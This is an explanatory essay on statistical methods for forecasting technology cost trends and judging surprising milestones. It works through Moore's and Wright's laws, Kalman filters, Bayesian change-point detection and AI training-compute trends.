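Farmer and Lafond's model adds random noise to Moore's law in the broad sense, which says that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. The main alternative is Wright's law, which says that costs fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of hindcast to compare the two on 51 of the 53 technologies.

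Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the errors of the two rules were highly correlated. For transistors, the unexplained yearly scatter was 0.240 under Moore's law and 0.226 under Wright's. For DRAM, it was 0.383 under Moore's law and 0.380 under Wright's. For hard disks, Wright's law did worse, with 0.314 under Moore's law and 0.364 under Wright's.

The rules nearly tie because of how production grows. If cumulative production rises at a constant rate, a fixed saving per doubling is also a fixed saving per year, so the rules are equivalent. Cumulative production rises smoothly because one bad year barely changes a total that includes every earlier year. For transistors, cost fell by about 0.85% for each 1% increase in cumulative production, which grew by 0.58 log units a year. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall in cost of 0.49 log units, compared with a measured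 0.50.

The test also favored Wright's law, because Lafond and colleagues based its forecasts on the actual production figures for the forecast years. A real forecaster would have to predict those figures too. For predicting when a milestone will arrive, Moore's law is simpler and about as accurate as long as production keeps growing at its usual rate.

When production surges, Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts, so an event that is surprising under one may be expected under the other. At the transistor's rates, one extra doubling of cumulative production would bring a cost milestone forward by about 1.2 years under Wright's law and not at all under Moore's. The forecasts also differ when growth in production slows, as it will have to for solar power, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Baumgärtner and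 Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast a solar cost in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. They regard the choice between the rules as an open question, and some researchers strongly prefer Moore's.

### Later tests against outcomes and experts

People who run hindcasts can see the whole record while they design the method, so forecasts whose outcomes came in later are a cleaner test. Farmer and Lafond published one for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper a year. Their formula puts the median for 2023 at $0.30, with a standard error of roughly a factor of two. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 price at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. Allowing for inflation since 2013 widens the gap a little, but it is still less than half a standard error. Baumgärtner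 and Farmer also report that actual renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% intervals of forecasts made with this method. Farmer helped invent the method, so an outside check would be stronger evidence.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such models with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made in various earlier years, against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release on the study from the research centre CMCC. But for five of the six technologies, both methods overestimated the cost.

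That shared miss counts against the models, but six technologies are too few to prove a general bias. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. Errors with a common cause are correlated, so five early milestones in related fields may all reflect the same surprise.

Experts have forecast other technologies poorly. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with outcomes too frequently outside the stated ranges. A collection of 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*. Measured against those forecasts, the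 price arrived 26 years early, but most of that gap came from error in the forecasts. Experts seem better at judging the characteristics of a technology, such as the complexity of its design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that turns such ratings into cost forecasts, whose ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for three energy technologies.

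Adding information to a bare trend does not always improve a forecast, although Farmer and Lafond expected that data on production, research spending or patents would help. In a test covering 2005 to 2023, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compared two ways of predicting which technical capabilities would advance in a given year. One used four facts about the frontier's history, and the other added twenty indicators describing the products on the market. In most years the extra indicators worsened the ranking of likely advances, and they led to overconfidence about the advances rated most probable.

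### Correcting for the number of metrics watched

Milestones make the news because they are extreme, while a supercomputer that arrives on schedule gets little attention. A forecaster who reads about a milestone has in effect searched all the metrics that could have made the news and picked out an extreme one.

Suppose somebody follows 38 independent trends, and each has a 2.5% chance of a large positive surprise (about two standard errors) while nothing unusual is going on. The chance of at least one is

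1 − (1 − 0.025)^38 = 0.62

or 62%. Even the typical largest surprise among 38 such trends is 2.1 standard errors. A single two-standard-error milestone is therefore what one should expect to see, and its absence would be slightly odd.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of metrics. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 2.5%, the chance for each metric must be at most 0.025/38, or 0.07%, which raises the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 3.2. In a ten-year forecast of transistor costs with autocorrelation, the milestone would then have to come 7.4 years early instead of 4.5, and for DRAM, 13 years early instead of 8. One can also correct the probability directly. A surprise with a one in 1,000 chance on one metric has a 3.7% chance of appearing on at least one of 38.

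This correction is too harsh when the metrics move together, as many computing metrics do, because the same chips drive supercomputer speed, cost per calculation and the price of training an AI model. The correction should then use the equivalent number of independent metrics, which can be much smaller than the full count. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that 42 countries' raw figures for the non-module costs of solar power (mounting, wiring, installation and permits) varied like only about five independent series. The chance of at least one 2.5% surprise is 12% with five independent series, compared with 65% with 42. A forecaster who can't estimate the equivalent number can try a low and a high value and check whether the milestone is surprising under both.

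Deciding which metrics to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. The count should include every measure that would have attracted attention if it had jumped, even variants of the same measure. MDGRAPE-3's makers could cite theoretical peak speed or cost per gigaflop, and other teams in other years cited other measures. Repeated checks also count. Someone who checks 38 independent trends for one-year surprises every year for a decade should expect to find nine or ten at the 2.5% level.

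It is much easier to pick the metrics beforehand than to correct for selection afterward. If a forecaster wrote down in 2020 that she would judge progress by one series only, she does not have to correct a surprise in that series for the other series that could have produced one. A newspaper reader who came across the same milestone would have to discount it heavily. New data on a metric that has already produced a surprise also need no correction, provided the forecaster commits to that metric before seeing them.

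### What the error estimates leave out

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of unit costs, using prices where costs were missing. They did not test forecasts of supercomputer records, benchmark scores or training compute, and the volatilities they found may not apply to these metrics. For example, a benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so its yearly changes can't keep following the same distribution. For metrics like these, a forecaster should estimate volatility from the metric's own past.

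The sample also favours successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond excluded thirteen technologies that had not improved significantly, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. They made that selection using each technology's full history, which forecasters at the time could not have seen. William Nordhaus raises a related objection in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, that technologies which failed in the market never enter such data sets. The error ranges therefore suit an established technology better than a new one that may still fail.

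The data include several structural breaks, times when a trend changed. The model has no term for these breaks, so they make the pooled errors larger. The resulting ranges are about right on average across many technologies, but probably too wide for a technology in a stable period and too narrow for one at a turning point. Space launch may have passed a turning point in about 2010. A statistical test in *From Sputnik to Starship* suggests that launch costs have since fallen faster with each doubling of the total payload sent to orbit. Error bars calculated before then would have reflected the slower earlier rate.

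The error formula also ignores uncertainty about the form of the model. *The structure of technological learning* shows that reasonable models of the cost of electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, can give materially different projections even with the same learning rate. The models differ in, for example, whether experience in one region lowers costs in another. Farmer and Lafond could not establish that their own model has the right form, because most of their data series were too short. They think θ probably differs between technologies, in which case using 0.63 for all of them would make the error bars too wide for some and too narrow for others.

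## Dividing a surprise between a one-off jump and a faster pace

When a milestone comes earlier than normal variation around the trend can explain, a forecaster can raise the trend's level, its slope, or both. Common forecasting methods differ widely in how they divide the same surprise between level and slope.

Suppose a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 0.50 log units a year over 37 yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.24. These are the figures for transistors, and at that pace cost halves every 16.6 months. Now suppose cost falls by 1.5 log units in one year, to 22% of the previous year's level instead of the expected 61%. If we call the yearly fall in log cost the gain, this year's gain is 1.5, which is 1.0 more than expected. That surprise equals two years of normal progress.

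### The random walk's answer

A random walk with drift treats every shock as permanent, so the whole surprise goes into the level. The drift is the average of all the yearly changes, and there are now 38 of them:

new drift = (37 × 0.50 + 1.5) / 38 = 0.526

The drift has risen by 1.0/38, or 0.026, which shortens the halving time from 16.6 months to 15.8. Ten years after the surprise, the jump in level lowers the forecast log cost by 1.0 and the faster drift lowers it by 10 × 0.026, for a total of 1.26 log units. This reduces the forecast cost by a factor of about 3.5. A cost previously forecast to be reached in ten years is now forecast to be reached in 7.6.

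About four-fifths of the revision to the ten-year forecast comes from the one-off jump, and the rest comes from the faster pace. The two would contribute equally only in a forecast 38 years ahead.

The drift moves so little because it is the average of the yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, leaving the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. One extra log unit in the last value therefore raises the drift by only one divided by the number of years.

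### The straight line's answer

The other common method fits a straight line to the logarithms by least squares. The example has 39 data points, including the new year. If the last point is 1.0 above the earlier trend, how far does the line move?

The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the observations, in which each year's weight is its distance from the middle year divided by the sum of all the squared distances. With n yearly points, the last year is (n − 1)/2 from the middle, and the squared distances add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Dividing one by the other gives the last point's pull on the slope:

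change in slope per unit of surprise = 6 / (n(n + 1))

For 39 points that is 6/1,560, or about 0.004. The halving time falls only from 16.6 months to 16.5.

The end of the line moves by an amount that statisticians call the leverage of the last point. As *Simple Linear Regression VI* explains, moving a point up or down moves the fitted value there in proportion, and the leverage is that proportion. Its formula, given by Chen, in *Leverage and Influence*, is

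leverage = 1/n + (distance from the middle)² / (sum of squared distances)

Here that is 1/39 + 361/4,940, or 0.10. The end of the line rises by 0.10, and ten years later the line is 0.14 higher (0.10 + 10 × 0.004). This improves the forecast cost by only about 15%, compared with a 3.5-fold revision under the random walk.

The line barely moves because regression treats the deviation as temporary, which is usually a poor assumption for costs. If the jump lasts and progress then continues at 0.50 a year, the end of the fitted line has covered only 42% of the jump after five years of data at the new level, and 69% after ten. The fitted slope keeps rising until the nineteenth year, when it peaks at 0.023 above the true rate. For almost two decades, a forecaster using the line would report that progress was gradually speeding up, although its pace had not changed.

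The last point affects the estimated slope much more in a short series than in a long one. Its effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of points in a regression, and inversely proportional to the number of points in a random walk. The table shows how the same surprise of 1.0 affects series of different lengths.

| Data points | Rise in slope, random walk | Rise in slope, regression | Ten-year improvement, random walk | Ten-year improvement, regression |
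|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 33-fold | 13-fold |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 8.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 4.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 39 | 0.026 | 0.004 | 3.5-fold | 1.15-fold |

With five data points, one surprising year cuts the fitted halving time to about a year under either method. So if a series that began four years ago suddenly speeds up, the change may come almost entirely from its last point.

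### The general model and the Kalman filter

Both methods are special cases of the local linear trend model, which Durbin (2004), in *Introduction to state space time series analysis*, sets out in three equations. In words, they are:

observed value = level + measurement noise

next year's level = level + slope + level noise

next year's slope = slope + slope noise

Each kind of noise has its own variance. If the level noise and slope noise are both zero, the level follows a straight line and only the measurements scatter around it, which is the regression model. If only the slope noise is zero, the trend is a random walk with drift, as Pollock notes in *Structural Time-Series Models*. If the measurement noise is also zero, the result is the random walk used above.

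The Kalman filter is the standard procedure for estimating the level and slope as data arrive. Each year it forecasts the next observation, subtracts the forecast from the observed value, and adjusts its estimates of the level and slope by separate fractions of the difference. These fractions are called gains, but this section calls them weights to avoid confusion with the yearly gain in the example. A quantity gets a large weight if the forecaster was unsure of it beforehand and the observation measures it with little noise.

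The random walk's 1/38 comes out of the same rule. After 37 changes, the variance of the estimated drift is 0.24²/37. The new yearly change measures the drift with an error variance of 0.24². The weight on the slope is therefore

(0.24²/37) / (0.24²/37 + 0.24²) = 1/38

This weight depends on the assumption that the true drift never changes. If the drift changes slightly at random each year, old data become less relevant and the latest change counts for more. In the next table, the level noise stays at 0.24 and there is no measurement noise.

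| Yearly wander in the slope (s.d.) | Weight on slope | New halving time | Ten-year improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 15.8 months | 3.5-fold |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 14.3 months | 6.0-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 12.1 months | 18-fold |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 9.9 months | 80-fold |

The past record rules out some of these rows. A drift that wandered by 0.10 a year would typically move by 0.6 over 37 years, which is more than its average value and too much to call the trend steady. But the record can't distinguish a wander of 0 from one of 0.02. With a wander of 0.02, the average pace in the first and second halves of the record would typically differ by about 0.07, and ordinary scatter alone produces a difference of about 0.08. So even with 37 years of data, a forecaster can't tell whether the right revision is 3.5-fold or 6-fold.

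A wandering slope also makes long forecasts too uncertain, because nothing stops it from wandering further. Scott (2017) shows this in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, using five years of daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index. The local linear trend's 360-day forecast had error bars so wide that they included a small chance of the index closing near zero. He recommends a slope that can depart from a long-run value but tends to return to it. With this change, the central forecast hardly moved, and the error bars became much more plausible.

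For a milestone, that modification means treating part of the faster pace as temporary. In the row with a weight of 0.19, if a fifth of the remaining extra slope fades each year, it adds 0.84 log units over ten years instead of 1.9. The ten-year improvement then falls from 18-fold to about 6-fold.

Measurement noise reduces the share of a surprise that goes into the level. In a simpler model without a slope, if the measurement noise is as large as the level noise, about 62% of a surprise goes into the level and the forecaster ignores the rest. Scott points out that this amounts to exponential smoothing, in which the influence of old data fades at a rate set by the ratio of the two variances. This matters for benchmark results and peak speeds, where a good part of a surprise may come from the measurement method.

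Sometimes a forecaster knows the date and cause of a jump. In Durbin's example, the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain dropped suddenly in early 1983, when a seat belt law came in. He and Andrew Harvey gave the law its own term in the model so the drop would not distort the estimated trend. A forecaster could do the same for a record that came from, say, a one-time change of benchmark.

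The filter's weights depend on the noise variances and the amount of past data, but not on the size of the surprise, so a surprise of 1.0 moves the slope ten times as much as a surprise of 0.1. This is an important limitation, because a surprise of 0.1 is routine in this example, while one of 1.0 is more than four standard deviations and suggests that something unusual happened. A forecaster should then consider what that might have been.

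### Three explanations for one year

Harrison and Stevens's 1971 forecasting system had separate models for a change in a trend's level, a change in its slope and a transient (a disturbance with no lasting effect). It used successive data points to calculate the probability of each. A small version with three explanations can be written out on one page.

Suppose that before the surprising year the forecaster believed the following:

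- The old trend would continue (93%). The year's gain would then follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.24.
- A lasting faster pace had begun (2%), with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.24. Cost would now halve every 8.3 months.
- A one-off jump would hit the year (5%), with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0. The jump could go in either direction, and progress would then return to the old rate from the new level.

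These priors are only illustrative. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability density of the observed gain of 1.5 under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The density of a normal distribution z standard deviations from its mean is exp(−z²/2) / (s.d. × √(2π)).

| Explanation | Prior | z | Density at 1.5 | Prior × density | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
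| Old trend | 93% | 4.17 | 0.00028 | 0.00026 | 1.6% |
| Lasting faster pace | 2% | 2.08 | 0.190 | 0.0038 | 23.5% |
| One-off jump | 5% | 1.00 | 0.242 | 0.0121 | 74.9% |

The surprise nearly rules out a continuation of the old trend and makes the faster pace almost twelve times as probable as before. But the one-off jump is still about three times as probable as the faster pace, because it started 2.5 times as probable and a gain of 1.5 was slightly more likely under it.

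A forecaster who never considered one-off jumps would reach a very different conclusion from the same data. If the 5% assigned to them goes to the old trend instead, the calculation compares 0.98 × 0.00028 with 0.02 × 0.190, and the probability of a faster pace rises to 93%. It rises that far because the only other explanation, the old trend, made the observation nearly impossible.

The 93% probability of a faster pace also depends on the extreme tail of a normal distribution. Replacing that distribution, for the old trend only, with a fatter-tailed Student's t-distribution based on 37 past changes lowers the probability to 75%. Including one-off jumps as an explicit hypothesis makes the result much less sensitive to the exact shape of the tails, and the same replacement then lowers the probability only from 23.5% to 22%.

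Once the old trend has been ruled out, the probability of a faster pace depends mainly on how common one-off jumps are compared with lasting accelerations. If both have a prior of 2%, the faster pace ends up at 43%, but raising the prior for jumps to 10% lowers that to 13%. The forecaster has to take both priors from the history of other technologies, because the technology's own smooth record doesn't provide them.

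A bigger surprise isn't always stronger evidence of a faster pace:

| Gain in the year | Old trend | Lasting faster pace | One-off jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 77.6% | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| 1.3 | 16.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.6% | 23.5% | 74.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The probability of a faster pace peaks at about 43% and then falls sharply, because a gain of 2.0 in one year is also unlikely at a steady rate of 1.0 a year. The fall is partly an artifact of allowing only one faster rate. If the new rate is instead uncertain, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the probability of a faster pace is 42% after a gain of 1.5 and 10% after a gain of 2.0. It still falls, so very large jumps look more like one-off events, at least when the forecaster thinks that rates of progress vary less than jumps do.

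Under the faster pace, cost falls about 22,000-fold in the following ten years, and under either of the other explanations it falls about 148-fold. Averaging the logarithms, weighted by probability, gives about 480-fold, which isn't a likely outcome under any of them. It is more useful to report a 76% chance of something near 148-fold and a 24% chance of something near 22,000-fold, with the ordinary scatter around each.

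### A second year of data

The next year's gain should return to around 0.5 if the surprise was a one-off jump, or be around 1.0 if the faster pace is real. We can distinguish these explanations better with that year's data than with data from the year of the surprise, because each explanation now predicts a narrow range.

Suppose the second year's gain is 1.0. The probability density of that gain is 8.8 times as high under the faster pace as under the other two explanations, so the odds on the faster pace rise from 23.5:76.5 to 206:76.5, and its probability rises to 73%. If the gain is 0.5 instead, the odds are divided by 8.8 and the probability falls to 3%. A gain of 0.75, halfway between, leaves the probability at 23.5%.

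One ordinary-looking year after a surprising one is better evidence of whether progress jumped once or sped up, because the surprising year mostly showed that something had changed.

This calculation assumes that nothing carries over from one year to the next. The autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond found weakens the test, because a one-off jump may take two years to show up fully in the data. With a carry-over of 0.19, their estimate for transistors alone, the expected second-year gain is 0.69 after a one-off jump and 1.10 under a faster pace. An actual gain of 1.0 then raises the probability of a faster pace to only about 40%, instead of 73%. With a carry-over of 0.63, the value that matched their pooled errors, the expected gain after a one-off jump is 1.13, and an actual gain of 1.0 would lower the probability of a faster pace to about 13%. The forecaster would need to wait for a third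 year, or look at shorter intervals and more than one supplier.

The three explanations also leave out a fluke of measurement, which Harrison and Stevens called a transient. If the surprising cost was an error or a brief sale below cost, the level should return to the old trend line, and the second year's gain should be about −0.5.

### Forecasts as averages of later forecasts

A forecaster can work out today how she would respond to each result that next year might bring. Averaged over those results, weighted by their probabilities, her later forecast has to equal the one she holds now. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from the basic rules of probability. For a milestone that may or may not arrive, the rule is

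probability now = P(arrives) × probability if it arrives + P(fails to arrive) × probability if it fails to arrive

So if an arrival would raise the probability of a faster pace, a failure to arrive must lower it.

At the start of the surprising year, the priors for the three explanations were 93%, 2% and 5%. Weighted by those priors, the chance of a milestone that requires a gain of at least 0.9 within the year is 7.5%. If it arrives, the probability of a faster pace rises from 2% to 18%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.7%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.075 × 18% + 0.925 × 0.7% = 2%, the same as the prior.

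A year without an early milestone considerably weakens the case for acceleration, though it makes no news. A forecaster who revises upwards after each early milestone but changes nothing in other years will predict faster and faster progress even if the trend is constant.

The rule restricts only the average revision, so one direction can be more likely than the other. After the surprising year, the forecaster puts the faster pace at 23.5%. There is a 31% chance that the next gain will be above 0.75, which would raise her probability to 64% on average, and a 69% chance that it will be below 0.75, which would lower it to 5% on average. She should expect to become less convinced of an acceleration, probably within a year, but 23.5% is still the right figure today. The progress she expects over a decade follows the same rule. It is now 6.2 log units, the average of a 31% chance of 8.2 and a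 69% chance of 5.3.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a simpler example. Somebody who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to check the newspaper, is 99% sure that she will become more confident. She can't raise her confidence in advance, because there is a 1% chance that she will learn she was wrong and her confidence will fall to zero.

He also shows that a probability has at most a 1/x chance of later rising to x times its current value. A forecaster who gives a faster pace a 2% probability must therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever raise it to 20%. If she thinks a single impressive chip could easily persuade her that the pace has increased, and that such a chip is quite likely to appear soon, her 2% is too low.

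Carlsmith found an error of this kind in his own work. He had put the risk of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if the systems were built. He realised that he expected to be considerably more worried than that when he was actually facing such systems, and concluded that 5% had been too low. A forecaster of computing can run the same check by asking what she would predict if the present trend continued for three more years. If she would then expect faster progress than she does today, merely because the machines would be impressive, she has left some of the trend out of her current forecast.

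The check works only if the later judgement is better. In Carlsmith's counterexample, a nervous flyer knows that his estimate of the crash risk will go up once he is on the plane, but he shouldn't raise it beforehand. Similarly, forecasters may be right not to adjust in advance for the excitement they expect to feel in the week after a product launch.

### The advice to "update all the way"

Some people go further and conclude from the same rule that anyone whose probability has moved in one direction for years should notice the pattern and jump straight to where it is heading. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* objects that a long series of small rises can be rational if there was always a small chance of a large fall.

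The example supports the objection. Suppose the second year's gain was 1.0, so the forecaster's probability of a faster pace has risen from 2% to 23.5% to 73%. There is a 66% chance that the third year's gain will be above 0.75, which would raise her probability to 94% on average, and a 34% chance that it will be below, which would lower it to 32% on average. The weighted average of the two is 73%, so her current probability already allows for the likely rise. Moving to 99% now would increase her expected error, measured as the squared difference between her probability and the truth, from 0.20 to 0.27.

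Hindsight makes the advice look better than it is. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains that evidence should on average favor whichever hypothesis is true, even though the forecaster's expected probability, averaged across both hypotheses, stays the same. Counting only whether the second year's gain was above or below 0.75, her 23.5% should rise to an average of 55% if the faster pace is real and fall to an average of 14% if it isn't. People who look back once the truth is known will therefore tend to see steady movement towards it, and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster was slow to update.

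New evidence doesn't always move a forecast towards the truth. Carlsmith, using an example he owes to Katja Grace, imagines a passenger in a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. A waterfall would kill her one time in ten, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. She is 80% sure that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, even though she will most likely survive.

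The advice does suit a forecaster whose method is designed to respond slowly. The regression line earlier in this section rose by 0.10 in the year of the jump and then kept rising slowly for decades. Someone who relies on such a line, but believes that cost improvements usually last, can predict most of those later revisions and should make them at once by moving the level by the full 1.0. The advice also applies when the milestone removes the one obstacle on which a forecast rested, for example when a forecaster expected slow progress only because she thought a certain manufacturing step was impossible, and a factory has now done it.

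A steady trend in someone's forecasts may also mean that they have already moved too far. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a person who hears one acquaintance after another adopt a belief and takes each conversion as new evidence, not knowing that they all rely on the same evidence. Computing records that share one generation of chips can mislead in the same way. A forecaster who treated the second such record as an independent second year of fast progress would go from 23.5% to 73% by counting the same evidence twice. She should return to 23.5%, but extrapolating her recent revisions would move her further from it.

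## Testing whether a trend has become steeper

Several years of data may be enough to tell whether progress has sped up, but one surprising year is not. A change point is the date when a trend's level or slope changes. Tests for one compare a statistical model in which the trend stays the same with one in which it changes. Researchers have tested for change points in the computing power used to train AI models and in what those models can do. Several of their results changed when they added later data, left out two AI models or replaced some of the tasks used to test the models.

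### Fitting a line with one break

The simplest method fits a line that may bend once:

y = a + b × t + c × (years since T, or zero before T)

Here y is the metric's logarithm, t is time, T is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. The forecaster fits the line by least squares for every possible T and keeps the date that leaves the least scatter around the line. Another term can be added to let the line jump at T as well as change slope. Without that term, the model can only fit a jump as a change in slope.

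A line with a break always fits at least as well as a line without one, because c can be zero. The usual remedy is to penalise extra parameters, as the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) does:

BIC = n × ln(sum of squared errors / n) + k × ln n

There are n data points and k fitted parameters, and a lower BIC is better. A bend adds two parameters, c and T. With 40 points, these raise the BIC by 2 × ln 40, or 7.4, so the bend has to cut the squared errors by at least 17% to be worth including. With 10 points, it has to cut them by 37%. A BIC difference of 2 corresponds roughly to a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better model, and a difference of 10 to about 150 to 1.

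This formula assumes that each point scatters independently around the line. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, though, one unusually cheap year lowers every later cost, so a break test can find bends in a series whose underlying pace never changed. It is safer to compare the average yearly change before and after the proposed break. With the transistor figures used earlier (a drift of 0.50, a volatility of 0.24 and 37 past changes), the standard error of that difference after m years is

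0.24 × √(1/37 + 1/m)

If the pace doubles, the difference between the old and new pace reaches about two standard errors after one year, although a one-off jump could produce the same result. Reaching that level takes four years if the pace rises by half and about 25 if it rises by a quarter, so a modest acceleration can go undetected for decades. These waiting times also assume that the forecaster knew beforehand when the pace changed. If she searches every date for the most striking difference, she will find larger differences by chance.

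### Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to each possible break date and to there having been no break. Suppose log cost fell by 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.0 in the last five years. The old pace was 0.5 a year, a faster pace would be 1.0, and before seeing the data the forecaster gave each year a 2% chance of being the start of the faster pace. For each possible start year, she multiplies the likelihood ratios, faster pace to old pace, for that year and every year after it.

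| Faster pace began in | Prior | Likelihood ratio against no change | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.7% |
| Year 2 | 2% | 5.7 | 6.6% |
| Year 3 | 2% | 21 | 24% |
| Year 4 | 2% | 5.7 | 6.6% |
| Year 5 | 2% | 8.8 | 10% |
| No change | 90% | 1 | 52% |

The data raise the probability of a change from 10% to only 48%, because the forecaster had to spread her 10% prior over five dates. Reporting only the best single date, year 3, with its likelihood ratio of 21, would make the evidence for a change look stronger than it is. If she had put the whole 10% on year 3 beforehand, perhaps because a new kind of chip was due then, the same data would have raised it to 70%.

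She can repeat the calculation each year, starting from the previous year's probabilities, and she can add one-off jumps as another possible explanation. The method also shows how uncertain the date of the change in slope is, which matters because the estimate of the new slope depends on that date.

### Comparing curves on unseen data

Another approach is to fit each curve to part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher divides the points at random into ten groups and predicts each group from the other nine. Most of the predicted points have neighbours on both sides, so the method mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps.

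An expanding window is a set of hindcasts from successively later dates, each using all the data up to that date. This is closer to what a forecaster does. A short data series allows only a few hindcasts, and they use overlapping data. As with other hindcasts, the researcher has usually seen the whole record before choosing which curves to test.

### Training compute and the two AlphaGo models

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years until 2012, so the growth rate appeared to have increased sharply just once over the full period.

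The series had only about 15 points. OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Its estimates for three systems first published in autumn 2016 differed widely, at 5, 31 and 79 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). The highest, for Google's translation system, included a rough adjustment of about 32-fold for the extra data in the production version. The doubling time measured from AlexNet is about 5, 4 or 3.5 months, depending on which of the three systems is the endpoint.

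OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of 2020 would have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis that found the actual multiple was 1.5.

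Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for 123 milestone systems and found a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), presents this as a correction to OpenAI's estimate, based on roughly ten times as much data. But the additional systems barely changed the result for the period OpenAI studied, so most of the revision came from later years. For the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months (95% interval: 2.8 to 6.2).

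From the end of 2017 to early 2022, compute doubled every 4.5 months, faster than the 5.7 months for the whole period. Both halves can show faster growth than the whole because the line fitted to the later half starts about 20 times lower than the earlier line ends. This is probably because a few very large game-playing systems raised the end of the earlier line, while the later sample included many ordinary systems. A forecaster who compared only the slopes would miss this drop.

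Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the largest models as a separate trend. On their account, the compute used to train ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while from late 2015 large companies trained models that used 10 to 100 times more compute, with a doubling time of about ten months. They admit that they first picked the large-scale systems by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Moving the threshold made little difference to either slope, but this doesn't show that there were two groups.

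The most extreme systems were AlphaGo Master, from early 2017, and AlphaGo Zero. By one estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million to train, compared with about $4.6 million for the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Sevilla and colleagues tested how much these two AlphaGo systems affected the trend in models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022.

| Record-setting models, 2016–2022 | With the AlphaGo pair | Without it |
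|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 7 | 9 |
| Growth per year | about 2.5-fold | about 3.2-fold |
| 95% interval for growth | 2-fold to 40-fold | 2-fold to 4-fold |
| Doubling time | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Share of variation the line explains (R²) | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Leaving out two models increases the number of records because smaller models that the pair had surpassed now count. The central estimate of the slope changes moderately, while the upper end of the interval falls from 40-fold to 4-fold. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. With the pair included, the doubling time is one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table.

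The pair raised the estimated growth rate in OpenAI's analysis, where the data ended with them, and lowered it in analyses where the data began around the time of their release. A forecaster who suspects that a milestone is an outlier should therefore run the analysis with and without it, and should expect its effect to reverse as new data arrive.

### A break test in detail

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates. It compared a simple exponential with three alternatives, which were a change of slope, a jump plus a change of slope, and a hyperbola. It excluded break dates that left fewer than ten points on either side. It measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, which means refitting the curves to 1,000 new data sets drawn at random from the original.

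Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed around 2018. After that, growth was 4.2-fold a year without the AlphaGo pair (90% interval: 3.6 to 4.9) and 3.3-fold with it (2.8 to 4.1). Compared with a straight line, a trend line with a bend improved the BIC by 38 points with the pair and by 21 without it, and it did better than the straight line in every bootstrap sample.

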